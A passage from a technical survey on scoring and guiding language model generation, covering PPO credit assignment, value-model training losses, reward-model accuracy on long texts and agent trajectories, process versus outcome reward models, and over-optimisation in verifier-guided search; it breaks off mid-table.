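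PPO usually mixes final rewards with bootstrapping. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets the proportions. At λ = 0, each value learns only from the estimate one token later. At λ = 1, it learns only from the final reward. In between, the target is a weighted average in which the weight of the final reward shrinks by a factor of λ for every token of distance:

weight of the final reward = λ^(tokens until the end)

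| Tokens until the end | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 100% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.004% | 100% |

The common setting is 0.95, which Yuan and colleagues trace to earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode. When a language model's response is rewarded only at the end, a token 100 places earlier gets just 0.6% of its target from the reward and the rest from the value model's own estimates for later tokens. Information about the reward can still reach early tokens over many rounds of training, but if the estimates start out biased, the targets mostly repeat the bias.

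The value model's estimates often start out biased, because developers commonly initialise it as a copy of the reward model, which gives early tokens low scores. The estimates then rise along the response simply because the text becomes more complete, and PPO credits nearly every token with improving the expected outcome. Each token's credit also includes the apparent improvements from later tokens, so the earliest tokens get the most undeserved credit. Yuan and colleagues found that the language model's responses became much shorter as a result, and its accuracy on mathematics problems fell soon after training began.

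VC-PPO makes two changes. Before the main training, it trains the value model with λ = 1 on responses from a fixed version of the language model, until the value model's predictions are reasonably accurate. During the main training, it keeps λ = 1 for the value model but uses a lower λ for the language model's updates, because the value model can average out noisy targets, while noise in the language model's updates does more damage.

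The test was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition whose problems require long chains of reasoning. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a context of 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO solved 5.6% of the problems and VC-PPO solved 41.9%. GRPO, which has no value model and gives every token in a response the same credit, solved 35.8%. With 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO solved 48.8% and GRPO solved 38.9%.

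It is less clear how much each change contributed. Without separate λ values, the AIME score at 8,000 tokens was 29.4%, the same score Yuan and colleagues give for a run in which both λ values were 1. If these are the same run, the drop shows the harm from noisy updates to the language model and is not evidence about fading credit in the value model.

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same company, ByteDance, kept both changes, added five more, some unrelated to value estimation, and tested the parts separately. The complete method scored 60 on the 2024 AIME, while ordinary PPO scored 5 and DAPO, a strong method without a value model, scored 50. Without the initial practice for the value model, the score fell to 11. Without separate λ values, it fell to 33, which Yue and colleagues attribute to the fading reward signal. A value model therefore helped when it was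 trained well, but a badly trained one was much worse than none.

VAPO also adjusts the language model's λ to the length of the response:

λ = 1 − 1 / (0.05 × length)

This gives a λ of 0.98 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. Removing the adjustment lowered the score from 60 to 45. With a fixed λ of 0.95, credit reaches back about 20 tokens on average, while with the new rule it reaches back about 5% of the response. But for the first token of a 10,000-token response, the weight of the final reward is still only about two in a billion. Early tokens get nearly all their credit through the value model's estimates, which is why it matters so much that the value model learns with λ = 1.

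These results show that a value model can learn something useful about responses of several thousand tokens, at least when a program can check the final answer, but not that the same model could guide generation. In PPO, the value model helps judge tokens that the language model has already chosen, and real rewards keep correcting the training over thousands of updates. In guidance, the scorer has to rank tokens before the language model has tried them, and its ranking immediately affects which token is chosen.

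### When every prefix has the same target

With λ = 1, the target for every prefix of a response is the final reward. This worked well in PPO, but Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a weakness when they used it to train scorers for guidance. Their paper, *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, is mainly about guiding only selected tokens, but it also compares two ways of training the values.

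The first is ordinary regression, which penalises the squared difference between the reward and each separate estimate. The resulting value models gave scores that varied noticeably at the beginning of a response and then became nearly constant, so the scores hardly distinguish one later candidate from another.

Flat scores may be correct, because the true expected reward also changes very little from one token to the next in a long response. Hu and colleagues therefore inserted the nonsense phrase "Banana elephant purple." at different points in responses and checked whether the scores dropped. With a value model based on Qwen3-1.7B, the phrase scored 5.2 standard deviations below the other tokens when placed at the very start, but only 1.2 below when placed a quarter of the way through.

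The training data may explain part of this. The value models learned from about 117,000 existing responses, many by other language models, rather than from rollouts of the model they would guide. If the first few tokens of a response already show how capable its writer is, a network can predict the final reward from them and gain little from the rest.

Hu and colleagues' alternative compares the reward with the average of all the estimates in a response:

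loss = (average estimate over all prefixes − reward)²

With this aggregate loss, individual estimates can differ as long as their average is right. The nonsense inserted a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through then scored 4.5 to 4.8 standard deviations below the other tokens. The scorer also marked down subtler faults, such as a repeated sentence, more than before, though less than the nonsense.

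The aggregate loss doesn't force any single estimate to equal the expected reward. If the reward is 6, estimates of 6, 6 and 6 for three prefixes have zero loss, but so do 0, 6 and 12. The estimates are therefore not values in the strict sense, and the theory of the exact next-token rule doesn't cover them. The case for the method is empirical. Hu and colleagues tested it by guiding two small base models at every token, with responses of up to 256 tokens. A separate reward model scored the responses to 100 harmful requests and 100 general instructions. Higher scores are better, and the scale has no natural unit.

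| Base model and task | No guidance | ARGS | Transfer Q* | Value model, same target for every prefix | Value model, aggregate loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | −6.47 | −3.51 | −4.52 | 12.99 | 16.25 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, general instructions | 1.81 | −9.57 | −2.94 | 3.13 | 5.53 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, harmful requests | −21.17 | −17.34 | −18.38 | −6.37 | −3.78 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, general instructions | −17.96 | −18.05 | −18.72 | −12.43 | −8.52 |

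On general instructions, ARGS and Transfer Q* scored below the unguided model in all four comparisons, though the differences were small for Llama. Both trained value models scored above the unguided model in every comparison. Comparing them with the older methods is not quite fair, because the value models learned from an 8-billion-parameter reward model, while ARGS and Transfer Q* used smaller ones that matched the size of the base model. The two value models learned from the same reward model, so the difference between them is better evidence about the effect of the loss.

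That difference depends on the task. On harmful requests, the value model with near-constant scores achieved about 85% of the aggregate version's improvement. On general instructions, it achieved 35% with Qwen and 59% with Llama. This is likely because the first few words often determine whether a model refuses a harmful request, and ordinary regression can distinguish between early tokens. The quality of a general answer depends more on what comes later. A scorer could therefore do well on tests of refusal in short responses even if it adds almost nothing after the opening.

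Noticing nonsense is also easier than predicting success. The inserted phrase is bad as soon as it appears, but a value model for long outputs has to recognise a sensible-looking choice that will cause trouble much later, which the experiment with inserted text doesn't test.

### Credit for whole steps

In agent runs, the distances are longer still, but the text has natural divisions. Each tool call ends one step and starts another, so a training method can assign credit to steps instead of tokens. Take a run of 30 steps with 500 generated tokens each, and a single reward at the end for completing the task:

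| | Credit by token | Credit by step |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in the run | 15,000 | 30 |
| Weight of the final reward for the first decision at λ = 0.95 | practically 0 | 23% |
| Typical change in expected reward per decision, at most | 0.004 | 0.09 |
| Tokens generated for one rollout from every decision point | about 112 million | about 230,000 |

The boundaries are also good places to score. The agent has finished a thought and an action, so the scorer doesn't have to judge half a phrase. Once the tool has responded, the effect of the action is often visible too. A failed test or an empty search result can help predict the chances of success better than the tokens that led to it.

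However, rollouts are harder to start from the middle of an agent run than from the middle of a text. A developer has to restore the files, web pages or databases to their state at that step, which may be impossible if the agent has already sent a message or changed an outside system. A tool may also respond differently the second time, which adds noise unrelated to the agent's choice.

Step-level credit also can't show which token in a step mattered. If an agent writes 500 tokens of sound reasoning and then enters the wrong file name, the whole step gets a low value. That value is enough to choose between complete candidate steps, but a scorer would need values for individual tokens to steer the agent away from the wrong name as it writes.

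## Do scorers lose accuracy as texts and trajectories get longer?

A scorer has to read everything written so far, which can reach tens of thousands of tokens in a long response or agent run. Most of the models tested judge long text less accurately than short text. Their accuracy can start to fall at 4,000 tokens or only beyond 64,000, depending on the model and the task, and a few models don't lose accuracy at all. Process reward models have an additional problem because they combine one score per step into an overall score for the response, and each step adds its own error.

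Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests in which a model judges or ranks finished text, so it applies only indirectly to guidance during generation.

### Long documents

In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built Long-RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers to a question about a long text. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They first tested four generative reward models, which are language models that write out a verdict instead of producing a number. The models had 8 to 70 billion parameters and judged 150 pairs of answers in each of seven length ranges.

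Below 1,000 tokens, most of the four models did well, and Skywork-Critic, a 70-billion-parameter model, was right nearly 100% of the time on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, all four fell below 50%. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on a synthetic reasoning task.

A score of 0% is too low to come from guessing. Tang and colleagues found that on long inputs the models often didn't follow the required answer format, didn't use the document or gave a verdict that contradicted their explanation. Part of the decline therefore comes from unusable answers, which are not a problem for a reward model that outputs a number.

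A model with a restricted set of possible outputs can still lose accuracy as texts get longer. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested one such model, Jev, on decisions about long texts. Jev was 93.5% accurate on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens but 74.5% accurate at around 20,000. Jev and two ordinary language models all used evidence in the middle of the text least.

The collapse at 4,000 tokens is also specific to the two tasks in that first experiment. On the full benchmark of seven task types, several models scored between 58% and 75% at this length.

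A later benchmark from the same group gives quite different results for some of the same models. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryRewardBench*, tested how well 13 language models judge the way another model manages its memory. A model can process a very long text in chunks while it keeps updating a summary of what it has read. The judges saw the original material, between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, and two such series of updates with their results, and had to pick the better one. Guessing again gives 50%, and unreadable verdicts count as wrong. Four models have results by length on both benchmarks:

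| Model and benchmark | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, Long-RewardBench | 60% | 45% | 33% | 46% | 37% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MemoryRewardBench | 65% | 58% | 58% | 45% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Long-RewardBench | 57% | 60% | 64% | 70% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MemoryRewardBench | 55% | 58% | 53% | 46% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B, Long-RewardBench | 48% | 35% | 23% | 45% | 25% |
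| Qwen3-8B, MemoryRewardBench | 59% | 58% | 60% | 55% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Long-RewardBench | 50% | 49% | 37% | 39% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MemoryRewardBench | 45% | 48% | 50% | 44% | 26% |

Only Llama-3.3-70B declines substantially with length on both. Qwen2.5-72B improves on one and gets worse on the other. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model on MemoryRewardBench, scored 71% at 8,000 tokens, 80% at 16,000 and 69% at 128,000.

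Longer text is unlikely to make judging easier, so the rising scores suggest that the pairs at different lengths were not equally difficult. Comparing models at the same length is therefore safer than following one model across a row. Scores at 128,000 tokens differ enough between models to show that scorers do not all stop working at the same length.

### Agent trajectories

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of agent trajectories. Both trajectories in a pair have the same task and tools, but one is worse, for example because the agent invents a tool result, follows an outdated plan or keeps repeating a failed call. The best of 21 evaluators, the language model Qwen-Plus, picked the better trajectory 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The best reward model with a numerical output averaged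 69%.

Accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply beyond 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than chance. It fell most steeply for language models that read both trajectories together. It fell more gradually for reward models that scored each trajectory separately, probably because they read only half as much text at once.

The sharp drop is probably based on few examples. The longest single trajectory has just under 30,000 tokens, so inputs above 32,000 tokens presumably contain two trajectories. The average is only about 6,500 tokens even in the category with the longest trajectories.

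Sorting the trajectories by number of turns gives a different pattern:

| Turns | Language models as judges | Reward models with a numerical output |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60% | 57% |
| 6–15 | 63% | 58% |
| 16–20 | 72% | 65% |
| 21–30 | 64% | 58% |
| 31 or more | 66% | 52% |

Accuracy peaks in runs of medium length, perhaps because the mix of tasks changes with the number of turns. But in the longest runs, the reward models were barely better than guessing, and guidance typically relies on numerical scorers like these.

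Scorers also make some errors that can occur only in long runs. Wang and colleagues found that evaluators often missed a change in the user's request partway through and rewarded the agent for completing the original plan. The evaluators also often failed to penalise a safety violation at the end of a run that followed many harmless, successful turns.

Judging single steps is also hard for current models. For *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), human experts labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 agent runs as helpful, neutral or harmful, and 20 language models tried to reproduce the labels. The models gave too many positive labels and struggled to tell neutral, exploratory steps from errors.

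### Long responses

In Long-RewardBench, the length comes mainly from the document in the prompt. A guided model may instead write a long response to a short prompt. Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to this in *Long-form RewardBench*. They inserted false or harmful statements at different positions in responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The better response in each pair had a true or harmless statement in the same place.

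GPT-4o, used as a generative judge, generally became less accurate as responses got longer, and was worst at detecting errors in the middle. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model with a numerical output was much less sensitive to length, but it detected errors near the end more reliably than earlier ones. The responses had one inserted error per 1,000 tokens, so the result doesn't show that the reward model would detect a single error in 8,000 tokens.

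Reading several responses together makes the input longer, but it lets a generative model compare them directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 74% of the time when it saw all the candidates together, but only 41% when it scored them separately. Separate scoring often produced ties, which Huang and colleagues counted as errors. Guidance needs to distinguish candidates that differ by a single token, so a scorer that often gives equal scores would be of little use.

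### How much retraining helps

Tang and colleagues also developed a way to train reward models for long inputs. The main difficulty is getting reliable labels, because even strong models misjudge very long texts. They had a strong model judge each pair using only the relevant passages, then put the rest of the document back to create a long training example with the same label. A second stage of training favoured verdicts that agreed with their explanations. Training each model took at most 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

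| Model | Average accuracy, 4,000–128,000 tokens: before | After | Accuracy on short text: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 31% | 58% | 84% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 62% | 82% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 61% | 71% | 73% |
| Selene-Mini-8B | 57% | 64% | 82% | 82% |

This brings small models level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged 61%, still only about 10 points above chance. The averages also obscure low accuracy at middle lengths. The retrained Qwen3-8B scored 87% at 128,000 tokens, but between 52% and 56% from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

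Some of the improvement probably comes from the scorers giving usable verdicts more often. When Tang and colleagues used their data to train two reward models with numerical outputs, accuracy rose by only about 2 points. They attribute the small gain partly to the models' higher starting accuracy and partly to the modest amount of long training data.

### How errors in step scores add up

A scorer that is fairly accurate on each step can still misjudge a long response if it scores the steps separately. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared PRMs with outcome reward models (ORMs), which give one score to the whole chain of reasoning.

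Let u₁ be the true probability that the first step is correct, u₂ the probability that the second is correct if the first was, and so on up to step T. The chance that the whole chain is correct is the product of these probabilities. A PRM has an estimate û for each one, and multiplying the estimates gives its score for the chain. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

log error of the combined score = sum over all steps of (log û − log u)

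Each term has a systematic part and a random part. The proof assumes that the variance of the random part, averaged over the steps, is at least σ². Errors more than k steps apart are uncorrelated. Errors closer together may partly cancel, but their covariance is never below −ρ, and σ² is greater than 2kρ.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. The variances contribute at least σ²T. At most kT pairs are close enough to be correlated, and each can subtract at most 2ρ, which gives

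expected squared log error ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) × T

The typical error therefore grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of steps. With independent errors of about 5% per step, the combined score is typically wrong by a factor of 1.2 after 10 steps, 1.6 after 100 and 4.9 after 1,000.

An ORM makes only one estimate. If its random error has variance at most τ² and its average squared bias is β², its expected squared log error is at most τ² + β², however many steps there are. But the proof assumes that neither τ² nor β² depends on length, and the benchmarks give good reason to doubt that for long texts. So the theorem identifies a source of error that ORMs avoid, but doesn't show that they stay accurate on long chains.

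In their experiments, Lee and colleagues used the lowest step score instead of the product, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but a related problem remains. Suppose a PRM wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, and one rejected step is enough to reject the chain. It would then reject 18% of correct chains with 10 steps, 64% of those with 50 and 87% of those with 100.

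### Fourteen domains and recovered mistakes

The main experiments used MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 domains, including law and health. Lee and colleagues trained four scorers from the same base models: an ORM and a PRM that output numbers, and an ORM and a PRM that write out their checks before giving a verdict. Each scorer chose among several chains of reasoning for every question.

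The generative ORM did best overall, the two scorers with numerical outputs performed about equally, and the generative PRM did worst. Lee and colleagues also grouped the chains by length, from one or two steps in the shortest group to between 14 and 162 in the longest. As the chains got longer, both PRMs lost considerably more accuracy than the ORMs in judging whether the final answer was correct.

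They also compared each domain's average number of steps with the scorer's improvement over majority voting, which picks the most common answer. The correlation was −0.61 for the generative PRM and −0.06 for the numerical one, compared with 0.40 and 0.32 for the corresponding ORMs. With only 14 domains, a correlation must exceed about 0.53 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, so only the generative PRM's result meets that threshold.

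The filtering of training data, rather than the combining of scores, may be the main reason for that result. Lee and colleagues kept a training example for the generative PRM only if its written checks agreed with step labels produced by a language model. Long chains often failed this filter, so fewer of them remained in the training data. The PRM helped least in the domains where the filter changed the length distribution most.

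PRM training has a more basic weakness with chains that recover from an early mistake, because it usually assumes that every step after a wrong one is also wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) still defines the correctness of a prefix this way. The assumption often fits. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), He, Li and colleagues found that about 68% of the passages in which models re-examined their own reasoning were useless. But in a set of human-labeled mathematics solutions, Lee and colleagues found that 15.3% of the chains contained a wrong step and still reached the right answer.

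PRMs did particularly badly on these chains. Increasing the scorer's size from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters improved the ORMs but made the PRMs worse, possibly because larger models learned the assumption more thoroughly. When Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other chains, the ORMs' performance fell markedly, which shows that the ORMs were not just recognising correct answers.

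### Where step scores do better

In mathematics, by contrast, the numerical PRM was better overall than the numerical ORM at judging solutions and at choosing the best of 16 answers on two standard benchmarks. Lee and colleagues had trained both on PRM800K, a dataset in which people had labelled each step. The smaller ORM did worse than majority voting. Among the generative scorers, the ORM still had a slight advantage.

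Label quality explains at least part of the difference. When Lee and colleagues randomly changed some of the human labels, the numerical PRM's performance dropped sharply. They recommend the numerical PRM for short chains with clean labels, and ORMs for long chains or frequent recoveries. The generative ORM took 0.057 seconds per chain, more than 100 times as long as the numerical scorers. That is fast enough for choosing among finished answers but too slow for scoring every token.

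For agents, a scorer that never sees the steps can miss serious faults. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with faults that left the reply unchanged. But it flagged the original, correct runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. When instructed to check each step, the same model flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. This strongly supports showing a scorer the whole run. It is weaker evidence for combining separate step scores, because an ORM can also read the intermediate steps.

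### From judging finished text to choosing the next token

A reward model that can't distinguish good long responses from bad ones limits any guidance built on it, because a value model trained on its scores can't learn the difference either. But moderate accuracy can still be useful. Wang and colleagues had evaluators choose among four attempts by an agent on a tool-use benchmark. Random choice scored 49.3%, and perfect choice would have scored 61.5%. Qwen-Plus scored 55.1%, achieving about half of the possible improvement over random choice, and a Skywork reward model scored 52.1%, achieving about a quarter.

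The benchmark accuracies don't measure how often guidance would choose the wrong token. Two trajectories in a benchmark can differ throughout, while the candidates for the next token share all the earlier text. A scoring error caused by that shared text may therefore cancel in the rescaling. However, the effect of a single token is much harder to detect than the difference between two trajectories.

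The effect of position is probably more relevant, because the newest token is always at the end of the text, where the Skywork reward model detected errors most reliably. Late in a long response, such a scorer might still detect an obviously bad phrase but miss a contradiction with something thousands of tokens earlier.

Errors that accumulate over many steps matter mainly when a method compares texts with different histories, as Best-of-N and sequential Monte Carlo do. When candidates share a prefix and the PRM's step scores are multiplied together, the scores for the shared steps are the same for every candidate and cancel out of the comparison.

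Using the lowest step score as the overall score is riskier. Suppose a PRM wrongly gives an early step 0.1, and two candidates for the next step score 0.8 and 0.3. Both now have an overall score of 0.1, so guidance has no basis for choosing between them. Using only the latest step's score avoids this, but a PRM that has learned to reject everything after a mistake will still give a low score to the step that corrects it, which guidance should favour.

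## What happens when guidance leads to text the scorer was not trained on?

Even a scorer that handles long inputs well has usually been trained on text that the base model generated without guidance. Guidance favours continuations that the base model would rarely generate. The scorer then scores prefixes that were rare in its training data, and each score affects which prefix it receives next.

### How guidance leaves the training data

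Suppose a value model for the three-letter task, which rewards only responses without a "c", is trained on a million responses from the base model. About 17,000 of them reach the tenth letter without a "c", about five reach the 30th, and probably none reaches the 40th. Guidance avoids "c" throughout, so from about the 40th letter on, its prefixes are all new to the value model. The value model may still score them correctly, especially with a rule this simple, but the training data can't be used to check this.

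Guided text from real language models also becomes rare under the base model. Zhou and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the guided model and the base model, Llama 3 8B, on MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students. The divergence was 7.1 for their method and 15.3 for Controlled Decoding. A typical solution from their method was therefore about 1,300 times more likely under guidance than under the base model. For Controlled Decoding, the ratio was about four million.

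Guided text also contains more overrated prefixes than a random sample would. When the scorer overrates an unfamiliar prefix, guidance makes that prefix more likely and continues from it. Guidance makes underrated prefixes less likely, so it may miss good continuations.

The true value function is correct even for a prefix that the base model would almost never write, because it depends only on how the base model would continue the prefix, not on where the prefix came from. The learned estimate, however, can become unreliable on such prefixes. Zhou and colleagues point out that an estimate that is accurate on the base model's text is not guaranteed to be accurate on guided text.

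The reward model is a separate source of trouble, because it may misjudge unusual complete responses. Better value estimates can't correct this.

### The imitation-learning bound

Researchers have long studied a similar feedback loop in imitation learning, where a learner watches an expert, such as a person driving a car, and learns to predict the expert's action in each state. One early mistake can put the learner in a state the expert never visited, where it is more likely to make another.

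Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose the learner chooses the wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps,

learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε

The learner has T chances to make a first mistake, each with probability ε, and after that mistake it may get up to T steps wrong. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction task that shows this growth. With an error rate of 0.1% on correct input, the formula for that task gives about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 284 in 1,000. If mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes, the numbers would be 0.1 and 1.

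The extra cost of the learner's mistakes depends heavily on whether the expert can recover from them. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the learner's error rate is ε in the states it visits, the extra cost over a horizon of T steps is at most uTε. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T.

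The quadratic bound does not carry over to guidance for several reasons, one of which is how rewards are given. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) writes the bound as the range of the total reward times the horizon times the error rate. It is quadratic only if the range grows with the horizon, as it does when every step earns a reward. A guided response usually earns one reward at the end, so the range is fixed and the bound grows linearly until it reaches the largest possible loss. A long conversation in which every harmful turn counts separately is closer to the quadratic case.

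Imitation learning can also avoid quadratic growth. Foster and colleagues analysed learners that maximise the log-probability of the expert's actions, which is also how language models learn to predict text. For a deterministic expert, a fixed reward range and a learner that uses the same parameters at every step, their bound on the loss relative to the expert doesn't depend on the horizon. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, this loss stayed the same or fell slightly as the horizon grew. Results for language generation were similar but less clear.

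This result doesn't carry over to guidance. An imitation learner trains on the expert's behaviour, so a perfect learner would never leave the training distribution. A value model trains on the base model's text, but guidance is meant to move away from that text, and would do so even with a perfect value model. Low error on the training data is therefore weaker evidence of good performance for a guidance scorer than for an imitation learner. Neither the quadratic bound nor the horizon-free bound predicts how far guidance will fall short over a long response.

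Ross and colleagues' remedy for this problem, DAgger, runs the current learner, asks the expert what to do in the states the learner reached, adds the answers to the training data and retrains. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) extended this approach to use information about how good or bad each action is, which is closer to learning values. Asking a human expert thousands of questions is expensive, but guidance has an advantage here because a developer working with text can use automatic rollouts instead.

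### Retraining on guided text

Zhou and colleagues train their value model on responses that the current guided model begins and the unguided base model finishes, with the switch at a random point. The training data therefore includes the unusual prefixes that guidance produces. Because the base model defines the true value, the final reward of each response is a correct sample of that value for its prefix. They then repeat the process with the improved value model, and the training target stays the same.

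A second round raised accuracy on held-out problems from 82.3% to 83.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 67.4% to 68.5% on MATH. Further rounds brought no major improvement. The second round also added training data, so better coverage of guided text may explain only part of these small gains.

*Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, which Liu and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, uses a simpler loop:

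1. The base model writes four responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. A value model with about 1 billion parameters learns to predict the final reward from every prefix of each response.
3. The value model guides the base model, and this guided model writes four new responses to each prompt.
4. The reward model scores the new responses, the value model trains on them, and the loop returns to step 3.

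Liu and colleagues used two rounds of training in their main experiments, one on the base model's text and one on guided text. The table shows average rewards when guidance chose among short blocks of tokens.

| Training | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE, trained on the base model's text | about 2.7 | 4.05 |
| One round | 2.82 | 4.25 |
| Two rounds | about 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Three rounds | 3.15 | |

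In dialogue, the first round of retraining on guided text raised the score by almost 0.3, and the next raised it by about 0.05. For summaries, the unguided model scored 3.2, and one round produced nearly all the improvement. Sampling several responses per prompt therefore mattered more for summaries than retraining on guided text.

On summaries, the older methods got worse once the KL divergence from the base model passed 0.4, while Liu and colleagues' method still improved at 0.8. This fits the explanation that distribution shift causes the errors, since a value model trained on guided text should have its greatest advantage far from the base model. However, the comparison does not separate the effect of retraining from that of sampling more responses.

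Rewards can also rise because guidance exploits the reward model's mistakes, and here the same reward model supplied both the training targets and the test scores. Liu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 compare dialogue responses. It chose the guided responses over the base model's 77.5% of the time, and FUDGE's over the base model's 64.9% of the time. The gain is therefore not limited to that reward model's scores, although this check didn't compare the rounds.

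In Liu and colleagues' loop, the guided model also writes the endings that the value model is trained on. In the painkiller example at β = 0.25, guided replies that start with "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" end well 93%, 98% and almost 100% of the time. A value model trained on these endings would give the three openings similar scores. If the expected-reward rule used those scores, 55% of replies would start with "Yes", compared with 35% under the exact rule. Later guidance could still make most of them end well, but only by departing further from the base model. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by letting the base model finish the text.

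Both loops correct overrated prefixes better than underrated ones. When guidance overrates a prefix, the guided model writes it often, and the lower-than-predicted rewards enter the next round's training data. The model seldom writes an underrated prefix, so the data contain little that could correct the estimate. Sampling more widely helps correct these underestimates. In a test on harmful requests, Liu and colleagues trained one value model on responses from a safety-trained version of Llama 3 and another on responses from a version without safety training. The second value model was better at guiding both versions. For the version without safety training, it raised the share of safe responses from 65% to 86%, while the first raised it to 81%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the second value model learned more because its training responses were more varied.

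The evidence covers short text. Liu and colleagues limited summaries to 64 tokens, dialogue responses to 128 and answers to general instructions to 1,024. Longer guided outputs can move further from the scorer's training data, so retraining the scorer could help more, but each round would also take more compute.

### When search finds the scorer's mistakes

Sampling more candidates gives a scorer more good options to choose from, but also more chances to make a serious mistake. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared guided search with independent sampling. In the guided search, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote several candidates for the next step of a solution. A scorer, either a value model or a PRM, kept the top-scoring eighth, and the search continued from those.

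The measure was coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was correct. The table shows how many percentage points of coverage guided search gained or lost compared with independent sampling on MATH, which has five difficulty levels.

| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +12 | −3 | +9 | −12 |
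| Level 3 | +21 | −16 | +12 | −43 |
| Level 5 | +7 | −24 | +3 | −38 |
| Level 5, with no level 5 problems in training | +1 | −33 | +5 | −39 |

Guidance helped at every difficulty level with one finished solution per problem, but with 32 it did worse than no guidance, especially on hard problems. Unfamiliar problems clearly worsened the value model's results but hardly changed the PRM's, which were already poor.

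Search is at a disadvantage on coverage because its solutions often share their early steps, while independent samples can try 32 different approaches. Search would lose some variety even with a good scorer. But Yu and colleagues also looked for where each failed search went wrong, by sampling several endings from the partial solutions. In 77% to 89% of the failures with the value model, the search had found a partial solution that could lead to the right answer, but the scorer had discarded every such candidate.

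*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) explains this as a problem of extreme values. Picking the highest-scoring candidates favours overestimates, as in FaRMA's training, and this bias grows with the number of candidates. If the errors are random and normally distributed, the largest of four is on average about 1.0 standard deviation above zero, the largest of 16 about 1.8 and the largest of 64 about 2.3. When most candidates are dead ends, one of them is likely to be overestimated enough to outscore the few good ones. The search then raises the score without improving the solution, which is called over-optimisation.

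The risk recurs at every step. If a search has a 1% chance per step of discarding every good candidate and can't recover, the chance that a good candidate remains after 100 steps is only 37%. Joo and Klabjan's analysis assumes that scores don't become less accurate as a solution progresses, so it describes the effect of repeated selection even when distribution shift doesn't grow. But a model that often corrects its own mistakes would have fewer dead ends than the analysis assumes.

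### A penalty for similar candidates

Joo and Klabjan's remedy, maximin search, changes how the search selects candidates and leaves the PRM as it is. The idea is that a PRM probably makes similar errors on similar text. If it overrates one partial solution, it may overrate all the close variants too, and an ordinary search could fill up with them. Maximin search chooses the set of candidates that maximises

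sum of scores − B × √(sum of similarities over all pairs in the set)

The similarity of two candidates runs from 0 to 1, and the sum counts each pair in both orders and each candidate paired with itself. The method estimates B, the assumed size of the PRM's errors, from how much the scores vary within a solution. Joo and Klabjan prove that if the errors vary smoothly with the text and stay within this size, the penalty equals the largest possible total error for the set. The method therefore maximises the lowest true total value the set could have.

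Suppose maximin search can keep two candidates and B is 0.4. Two near-copies score 0.90 and 0.88, and an unrelated candidate scores 0.70. The near-copies have a total score of 1.78 and a penalty of 0.80, which leaves 0.98. The best candidate and the unrelated one have a total score of 1.60 and a penalty of 0.57, which leaves 1.03, so the search keeps this more varied pair.

Joo and Klabjan tested the method with two small language models and an existing PRM with 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems.

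| Model and number of candidates | Best-of-N | Ordinary PRM search | Maximin search |
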